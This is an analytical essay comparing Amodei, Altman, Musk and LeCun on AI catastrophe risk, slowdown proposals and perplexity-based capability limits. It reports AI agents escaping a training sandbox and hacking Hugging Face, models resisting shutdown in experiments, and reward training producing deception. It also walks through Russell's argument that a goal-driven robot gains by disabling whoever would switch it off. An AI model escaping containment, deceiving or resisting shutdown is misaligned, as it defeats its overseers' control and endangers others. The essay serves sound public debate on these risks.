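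His botnet forecast is also more useful than his odds. Nobody can check whether a 25% chance of catastrophe was right, but by September 2027 people will know whether agents have become able to take over large parts of the internet. He didn't explain how he arrived at six to 12 months, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

Neither reason explains why Amodei rejected a slowdown in 2023, when he already put the risk at 10–25%. He wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models do misbehave, which he says makes them a "gold mine" for researchers. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical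 capability could greatly reduce the risk.

So Amodei's estimate of what a delay could achieve changed the most. His argument is a good one about alignment research, and it resembles Christiano's old view that people can learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems. But a slowdown has other uses. Amodei himself lists public debate as one, and he later delayed a training run partly to protect Anthropic's models from theft. People could have worked on laws and security in 2023 without any misbehaving agents to study, so he dismissed the earlier proposals too easily.

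Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would require government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify them.

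Amodei asked companies to slow the improvement of their models, though he did not want them to stop training. Some coverage made this request sound smaller. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described it as a call for companies to slow the rollout of powerful tools, but a company could delay a release for months while using the unreleased model to build a stronger one.

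Altman and Musk both backed the call the day it came out, according to Murphy (2026) in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Altman's support went only slightly further than what he had told Axios ten days earlier. Later that month, he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman each published a plan. Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He wanted time to improve the models' alignment and the security protecting their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the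 delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

The second measure was a waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones, so that the new model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. If a company trained such a model every 90 days, the wait would keep the newest model out of that research for about 16% of the cycle. The slowdown would be well below 16%, because the company could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

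Amodei called this an experiment. He wants legislation to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Michael Parekh. In the same example, that would cover between two-thirds and all of the cycle, so new models would contribute little to their immediate successors. He presumably chose 14 days for Anthropic because its rivals do not have to wait at all.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how capable AI becomes. Constantin (2026) sets out their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: the limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people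 can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

The reason Altman and Brockman gave for limits is the clearest change in Altman's thinking since 2015. In "The Gentle Singularity", he wanted to solve alignment and then spread superintelligence as widely as possible. Now they wrote that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People who can't follow an AI's reasoning can only trust it, even if its intentions are good. Hinton expects even a benevolent superintelligence to take control, but he considers this a likely part of a good outcome, while Altman wants to prevent it.

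He was already moving this way in a New York Times interview on 18 November, when he warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He said he and Brockman agreed that giving it up would be a "terrible idea". However, EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) notes that the two men differ over the risks and the safeguards, so the post may be a compromise between them.

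OpenAI's proposal is bolder than Anthropic's waiting period because a threshold stays in place until someone shows that it is safe to cross, while the waiting period ends after 14 days. OpenAI's proposal is also much vaguer. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Anthropic's waiting period is a small restriction, but outsiders with access to the company could check that it complies.

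Amodei has asked for thresholds too. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. The companies therefore agree on the principle, but to apply it they need a way to measure how capable a model is.

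### Whether perplexity can serve as a limit

OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

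If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. If that probability rises to 1/5, its perplexity falls to 5. Because lower perplexity is better, a "limit" on it would mean that companies agree not to go below a certain value.

Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for it the week before in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most techniques for building AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, so better prediction is the best single sign of progress. He published OpenAI's own measurements even though they would help competitors.

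Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has kept working as a measure while models have outgrown many other tests. It also improves on a limit on computing power because it reflects gains in efficiency. A company that finds a more efficient training method will get a better perplexity from the same number of chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee making this point, and he considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

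Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable.

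A limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity would have allowed OpenAI's later and more capable o3. According to Lorica, the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

By Lorica's account, Kaplan also warned that a limit would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. That incentive would be strong if they could not improve their models' predictions. More reinforcement learning could make AI more dangerous, because it seems to produce deception and cheating. Bengio and Christiano both trace much of this behaviour in recent agents to training that rewards results. Companies could also use the time to look for better training methods, then advance all at once when the limit loosened.

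*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov's paper on models whose weights anyone can download, suggests how much a limit might slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity released at different times, capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, a year's worth of progress would take nearly two years under a fixed limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to those labs, and calls this slowdown the most that a limit could achieve, since companies that couldn't improve perplexity would work harder on everything else.

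Even so, doubling the time available would gain far more than Anthropic's six weeks. Kaplan's criticism is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one if it is used alongside tests of finished models. He and Pachocki agree on more than the exchange suggests, because by Kaplan's own summary, Pachocki proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements".

### Why neither company has stopped

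The obvious objection to both men is that they are still building what they say could destroy humanity. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning that competition. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf concluded that companies like Anthropic should not regulate themselves, even if their concern is genuine. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in what Ortutay calls the largest initial public offering on record. Others go further than Karpf and suspect that the warnings are marketing.

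Both companies can point to sacrifices they have made. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily confirm this. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought lying about such a public promise would be too risky because an employee would expose it. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle this if they were free to report what they found. Investors were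 not worried, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

Both men cite competition as their main reason to keep building AI. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind careless ones. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

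RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic has a chance w of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.2w

If Anthropic stops, the chance of a good outcome is 0.6, so continuing always looks better if Anthropic's presence has no effect on how everyone else behaves. But if the extra competition makes all the companies hurry, and this lowers the chance by five percentage points whoever wins, the chance if Anthropic continues is 0.55 + 0.2w, where w is its chance of getting there first. Anthropic should then continue only if w is more than 25%. If hurrying lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten points, w must be more than 50%.

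Amodei acknowledges this drawback. He wrote in November that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the influence outweighs the acceleration, and his evidence is that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates cite those practices as their reason for turning the rivals down. Rivals may well copy a practice that helps them recruit, but they have less reason to copy one that sets them back months, such as a long delay in training.

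Each company used to be able to argue that the other would carry on regardless. That argument is also weaker now that both chief executives have publicly asked for common limits. In the United States, they still have to agree on rules they can check and make them binding on companies that have not volunteered.

Competition from China is a harder problem. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up at least an eighth to a quarter of that lead. American companies could take several delays of that length without losing the lead if they took them together. But the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk are longer than the whole lead, so by his figures, getting them would require slowing China's progress or reaching an agreement with it.

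## Elon Musk: long-standing warnings and changing odds

Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown within hours. He had been warning the public about AI for twelve years. In August 2014, after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he posted on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to summoning a demon (Afifi-Sabet, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, 2026). In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter eight years later.

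Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others that December. He has said he wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind and, in his view, had a near-monopoly on AI. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts his contribution at about $38 million. Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing its own AI.

His bleakest estimate also dates from before ChatGPT. In November 2017 Rolling Stone quoted him telling staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that there was maybe a 5 to 10% chance of making AI safe. He did not say what failure would involve, and he was talking to people whose work he considered part of the remedy. If failure meant catastrophe, his implied estimate of the risk would be 90% or more, close to Yudkowsky's. A year later, he said in an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk* that humans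 must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

### The estimates since 2023

Musk avoided percentages in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In May 2023, he told a Wall Street Journal event that there was a small but nonzero chance of AI annihilating humanity. That November, he told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would "most likely" have a positive effect, but warned that stories about genies who grant wishes usually "don't end well" (Fortune, 2023). GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) remarked after that conversation that Musk "has long played it both ways".

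Musk's first widely reported percentage came in March 2024, at the Abundance Summit. He said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton's estimate of about 10% or 20%.

| Date | Setting | Figure or wording | Outcome | Basis he gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal event | Small, but above zero | AI annihilates humanity | None |
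| November 2023 | Talk with Rishi Sunak | "Most likely a positive effect" | AI's overall effect | None |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | Agreement with Hinton |
| October 2024 | Investment conference in Riyadh | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | Annihilation | None |
| March 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | 10–20% | Killer robots annihilate humanity within 5–10 years | None |
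| July 2025 | Launch of xAI's Grok 4 | Most likely good | AI's effect on humanity | None |
| July 2026 | The Economist | "Not zero" | Unspecified risk from AI and robots | None |
| September 2026 | China Central Television | 10% | People are "replaced" | None |

The only basis Musk gave for any of these figures was Hinton's opinion. Musk's 10–20% therefore shows that he found Hinton's number believable, which is much weaker evidence about the risk than an independent estimate would be.

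Most of the percentages refer to human extinction, but the meaning of two is less clear. In Riyadh, Musk said only that AI might go bad. In China Central Television's published translation of the Chinese interview, he gave a 90% chance of a prosperous future and a 10% risk of being replaced. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) describes the same 10% only as a negative scenario. Musk can hardly have meant replaced at work, because in his good scenario robots do nearly all the work and everyone is rich. He probably meant that machines would replace humanity altogether, but the translation is ambiguous.

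Musk put the risk at 20% when he spoke to Rogan in February 2025, and a few weeks later he gave Cruz a range of 10% to 20%. In September 2026 TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) presented that range as new, but Cruz was probably retelling what Musk had said on Cruz's podcast 18 months before. The fall from 20% in February 2025 to 10% in September 2026 therefore doesn't show that Musk became less worried.

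In July 2026, The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk twice whether he still held his 10–20% estimate of the risk. He first said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". The second time, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe. According to the summary attached to the transcript in CEOInterviews.AI's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he maintained the old estimate, but nothing he said in the transcript goes that far.

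Minton Beddoes also asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10–20% chance of blowing up. He said yes, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, and added that all anyone could do was try to make the bad outcome less likely. Hinton uses a bus with a 10% chance of crashing to make the opposite point. An astronaut who accepts those odds risks only their own life, but most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have not agreed to the risk.

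The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) pointed out that Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. His calm was therefore not a response to the breach. But he had known about it for two months when he gave Chinese television an estimate of 10%, the bottom of his usual range. Amodei cited the same incident as a main reason for slowing down.

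### Abundance without control

In the Economist interview, Musk said AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. He thought humans would probably no longer be in control in ten years, because the gap between AI and people would be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and nobody expects chimpanzees to be in charge. He still called "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome.

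This makes his 10–20% hard to compare with figures that count a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe. Musk thinks a loss of control is more likely than not within a decade. If he also thinks the loss would be permanent, as the chimpanzee comparison suggests, his implied chance of existential catastrophe in this broader sense is above 50%. He reports a much lower figure because he counts a future in which machines rule and people prosper as a success. Christiano would call that future an AI takeover, and Altman now says he would rather never build superintelligence than let that happen.

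### Why he builds it

Musk started building AI to stop Google from controlling it, and he admits that this went badly. He now considers Anthropic, an offshoot of OpenAI, the leader in AI, and he told The Economist that the knock-on effects had accelerated the technology, "which wasn't really my intention".

Since everything he tried seemed to speed AI up, Musk concluded that he could either be sad about it or "join the club". He could just as reasonably have concluded that founding another AI company to make the technology safer tends to add one more competitor. He told Chinese television that his latest model, Grok 4.7, was not as good as Anthropic's newest, and that he expected to catch up with the leading group next year. A trailing company adds to the pressure on its rivals but has little influence over what the first superintelligence will be like.

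Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is weaker evidence of his views on AI risk than it might seem. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the organisation's non-profit mission, and asked for $134 billion and a return to non-profit status. Someone who feared AI might well want a non-profit to develop it, but Musk had started a for-profit AI company himself by the time he sued, and his claim was about money and promises rather than extinction. The jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

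### The case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk's most distinctive reason is that he would build a safer kind of AI. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he planned an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. He argued that such a system would be unlikely to wipe people out because they are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched xAI that July, he said he is a great fan of Mars but finds it much less interesting than Earth because it has no people.

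Musk also argues that developers teach an AI to deceive when they train it, out of politeness or politics, to say things it has reason to believe are false. He likes to cite HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the astronauts and ends up killing them.

The argument about honesty is the better of the two. An AI that reliably told the truth would be much easier to supervise, because people could ask what it was planning. Bengio wants honest AI for a similar reason, but his original design had no lasting goals. Musk would instead give his system a goal and trust that it happens to be compatible with human survival.

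The main objection is that an AI could find people interesting without caring about them. Scientists find mice interesting, but they breed them in cages and dissect them. An AI that wanted to learn as much as possible about people might run experiments that no one would consent to, or keep a few thousand people and use the rest of the planet for telescopes and computers. It might also find that it could design something more interesting than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in their book, arguing that healthy, free people are not the most efficient means of discovering truths. The comparison with Mars shows at most that an Earth with people is more interesting than a bare rock, but the AI would be choosing among everything it could build here.

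Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody knows how to give an AI a precise goal, so a company that aimed for curiosity would probably get something else. Grok's history gives their argument some support. In July 2025, the day before xAI presented Grok 4, Grok praised Hitler on X after xAI changed its instructions, and the company apologised. Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI was having trouble getting truthful answers from a chatbot, which should be much easier than making a superintelligence value truth permanently. Neither episode refutes Musk's theory, though, since a better-run company might have avoided both.

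At the Grok 4 launch, Musk thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

### From a pause to "enjoy the ride"

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the date on the letter. Critics thought he was trying to hold his rivals back while he caught up. When he launched xAI that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic.

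By July 2026, Musk no longer wanted a pause. He told The Economist that people would probably be wrong to stop AI even if they could, since he expected it to make everyone rich. This is his clearest reversal since ChatGPT, but he gave no new reason for it. In 2023 he already thought that AI was unstoppable and that its effects would most likely be good, and he still wanted a pause. Since then, his estimate of the chance of disaster has, if anything, risen, from small to 10–20%.

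The reason is also too weak to support the conclusion. About 60 million people die each year, so even if abundance could prevent all those deaths, a five-year pause would lead to about 300 million more deaths, under 4% of the world's population. A pause that cut the risk of extinction from 15% to 11% would therefore save more lives than it would lose, even without counting people not yet born. Nobody knows whether a five-year pause would reduce the risk that much, but Musk did not argue that it wouldn't.

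His attitude seems to have changed. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that AI can still move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, and observes that his decision to be cheerful suits his business interests. The larger change came earlier. In 2017 he told his Neuralink staff that the chance of success was 5 to 10%, but since 2024 he has put the chance of a good outcome at 80 to 90%. Although "success" is vague, that looks like a large change of opinion, and he has never explained it.

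### "Dario is right"

Musk responded to Amodei's essay on 12 September 2026 with "Dario is right." Headlines counted him among the supporters of a slowdown, which would have been his second reversal within two months. According to 凤凰网, he soon clarified that he agreed with Amodei about the seriousness of the risk but did not accept the whole plan for slowing down and regulating AI. With that clarification, the post is consistent with what he told The Economist in July.

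Musk also made no commitments. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that, on the same day, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators the access Amodei had proposed. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) called Musk's post "three words that cost Elon Musk nothing".

Three days later, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk mocked OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. The same criticism could be made of him, since SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had already gone public and he had been giving odds at least that high for two years. When the conversation turned to fears about AI, he joked that we are all going to die anyway. TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026) used the line as its headline.

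Musk set out his own proposal in July and repeated it at the summit. Leading labs, including Chinese ones, would get a week or two to test each other's models before release, and would report any dangers to the US and Chinese governments. He also wants the companies to talk every week or two, and told Chinese television that the two countries should set up a working group on AI safety rules. Rivals have expertise that officials lack and a strong motive to find faults, so the plan could start quickly and might catch a lot. But the testing would begin only when a company was ready to release a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before competitors would have had a model to inspect.

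## Yann LeCun and others who reject the danger

Yann LeCun puts the chance that AI ends in disaster close to zero, whereas Musk, though cheerful about AI, usually puts it at 10% or more. Lists of p(doom) estimates tend to show LeCun below 0.01%, with the comment that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out. In October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" about extinction and had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

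LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, but he argues that this need not be dangerous. He says that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that today's language models will never reach human level. In his view, their successors can pursue the objectives people set, within guardrails, and engineers will make those systems safe step by step, as they did with aircraft.

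### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to survive and dominate because those drives helped their ancestors reproduce. Because AI did not evolve, they argued, it will have no such drives unless someone builds them in. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are nearly as clever as people but mostly live alone and have no interest in ruling anyone. He told TIME in February 2024 that even within our own species, "the smartest among us do not want to dominate the others".

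This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but Hinton and Yudkowsky worry about subgoals, which don't require resentment. Stuart Russell made this point to LeCun in a long Facebook argument in October 2019, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable that person without a penalty, its expected score rises to 1. The highest-scoring plan is therefore to attack the person, even though the robot has no survival instinct.

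LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would leave out a penalty for harming people. In this example, any penalty above 0.05 would be enough. But designers would have to anticipate every harmful shortcut, and Russell expected a very capable machine to find some they had missed. The two disagree about how well people can specify an objective.

The models that resisted shutdown in the experiments Bengio cites didn't evolve either, yet they behaved as if they wanted to survive. LeCun could answer that they learned this from human text or badly chosen rewards, and that a better design would avoid it. His first claim would then hold only for the better design, so it matters which kind of system reaches human level first.

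### What text leaves out

LeCun expects language models to stall because they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen in the physical world, including the results of the system's own actions. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table. He thought no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later.

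He has a better argument from quantity. In March 2024 he estimated that a large language model trains on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁷ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data. LeCun later cut his figure for the optic nerves to 2 megabytes a second and raised the one for text, which made the two totals roughly equal. The comparison still shows that vision is a rich source of data that text-only training leaves out. But most of each video frame repeats the previous one, so a byte of video may teach much less than a byte of a physics textbook.

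His other technical argument is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreparably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

Under LeCun's formula, if the chance of error per token, e, is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never is. But the formula assumes that a model can't fix its mistakes. If it fixes 99 in 100 of them, e falls to 0.001%, and the 10,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time. Later models check and revise their work, and they have produced long mathematical proofs that the formula would make nearly impossible.

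LeCun has partly allowed for this. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he described current AI as replaying knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 “AI 인류 지배는 공상과학”* (2026). The exception is a large one, since an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI research itself also consists largely of mathematics and software, so systems good at both could help find whatever language models lack. LeCun could be right that today's models will never reach human level, but other systems might still reach it soon.

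At an event in Seoul the same day, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions, as Nam (2026) reports in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. This limitation matters a great deal for factory robots, but much less for an AI that does harm by hacking computers or persuading people.

His company, AMI Labs, is trying to supply the missing part with a method called a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A program that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves, which nobody can predict. LeCun's method converts the present scene x and the next scene y into shorter lists of numbers, Enc(x) and Enc(y). It then trains a predictor to get from the first to the second, given an action a:

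error = ‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

The program could reduce its error to zero by giving every scene the same numbers, but it would learn nothing. Researchers therefore have to add rules that force different scenes to produce different numbers.

### Objectives within guardrails

LeCun would put such a world model inside a planner, which he described in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The planner would consider many courses of action, predict where each one leads, and carry out the one with the lowest cost:

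cost of a plan = distance from the objective + penalties for breaking guardrails

LeCun's proposed planner would check every plan before acting. A kitchen robot, for example, might get a heavy penalty for any plan that involves swinging a knife near a person. No prompt could remove these penalties, because they would be built into the system. A language model has only a trained tendency to avoid bad answers, which an unusual prompt can get round. When Hinton proposed giving AI a maternal instinct in August 2025, LeCun called it a simplified version of his own idea and suggested empathy and submission to humans as guardrails.

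The penalties work only if the system can recognise harm in the futures it predicts, and it would have to learn much of this ability from imperfect data. Suppose its guardrails wrongly approve one harmful plan in 10,000, these mistakes are independent, and the harmful plans would otherwise score best. A planner that considers 100 harmful plans has about a 1% chance of finding one that gets through, and a planner that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one. The guardrails therefore become less safe as the planner becomes more capable. Bengio's planned agent faces the same problem.

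A safe design also protects people only if companies use it. OpenAI and Anthropic build their agents from language models and train them on rewards, without guardrails of LeCun's kind. If he is wrong that those models will stall, his alternative may come too late. Of his four claims, his case therefore depends most on the one about language models, which events since 2022 have also weakened most.

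### Safety by engineering

In June 2023 LeCun told the BBC that people feared human-level AI because they could not imagine how to make it safe. He compared this to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable. He used the comparison again in Seoul, where he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

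Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and tell manufacturers what to fix. Yudkowsky objects that this wouldn't work for superintelligence, because no one would survive its first failure to investigate it. LeCun's best answer is that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule humanity. Christiano long expected similarly gradual progress, but now doubts there will be enough time to learn from weaker systems.

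The comparison with aviation also supports stricter rules than LeCun has wanted. Aviation authorities must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and even a prototype needs permission to fly. In 2023 LeCun favoured regulating AI products but not research and development. Rules for products alone would have missed the Hugging Face breach, as would Musk's pre-release checks. LeCun blames the breach on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents.

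### How steady he has been

LeCun wrote on X in March 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter and disagreed with its premise. He then joked that the year was 1440 and the Catholic Church wanted a six-month moratorium on the printing press. When the extinction statement came out in May, he replied that superhuman AI was "nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks", largely because it did not exist yet.

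That June he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won under rules that reward the side that changes more minds, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

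LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years to start AMI Labs. He had come to see language models as a dead end on the way to superintelligence, while Meta was investing heavily in them. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI Labs as a Paris company building world models for industry.

| Date | Setting | The danger | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
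| May 2023 | X | Far down the list of existential risks | No design yet for even dog-level AI |
| October 2023 | Financial Times | Debate is "very premature" | No design yet that learns as well as a cat |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman's podcast | AI will not escape in a sudden event | At least a decade, probably much more |
| October 2024 | Wall Street Journal (danger); X (timeline) | "Complete B.S." | Several years, if not a decade, and possibly much longer |
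| November 2025 | Financial Times summit | Not asked | Perhaps 5 to 10 years to find a new method, then longer |
| October 2026 | Fortune | Not worried "at all" | No date reported |
| October 2026 | Seoul | AI takeover is science fiction | Gradual progress, no date reported |

LeCun's timeline shortened during 2024. In March he treated a decade as the minimum, and by October it was close to his central guess. He pointed out that this hardly differed from Altman's forecast of superintelligence in "a few thousand days". A year later he sounded more cautious again, expecting the new method alone to take five to ten years. His estimates have moved much less than Hinton's or Bengio's, and not always in the same direction.

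None of this changed his view of the danger, and by his own reasoning it should not have. If the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 0.01%, raising the chance of AGI within 20 years from 60% to 90% raises the overall risk only from 0.006% to 0.009%. But a shorter timeline weakens his other argument from 2023, that it was too early to discuss safety. If human-level AI may be ten years away, researchers have good reason to start now, especially if LeCun is right that safety takes long, patient engineering.

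LeCun's conclusion has stayed steady, but some of his arguments for it have changed. His lecture slides in 2023 described language models as "not controllable", and he thought their accumulating errors could not be fixed without a major redesign. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune these models not to give dangerous answers, and he exempted mathematics and software from his criticism of what they can do. These changes make current AI sound both safer and more capable, yet he still puts the danger close to zero. He might have good reasons for that, but he has not explained how much evidence it would take to change his mind.

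### From arguments to motives

LeCun was already questioning AI companies' motives in October 2023, when he told the Financial Times that they wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Later that month he made the same accusation against Altman, Amodei and Hassabis by name. He also told Tegmark that he was, like Hinton and Bengio, "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

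LeCun thinks most people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, so a few companies that controlled those assistants would have enormous power over what everyone reads and believes. He wants open-weight models to prevent that, which is why he keeps returning to the printing press comparison. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he used it in June 2026 to criticize a US block on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. A headline that month in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026) quotes him as calling it medieval obscurantism to block an AI because you think it is dangerous.

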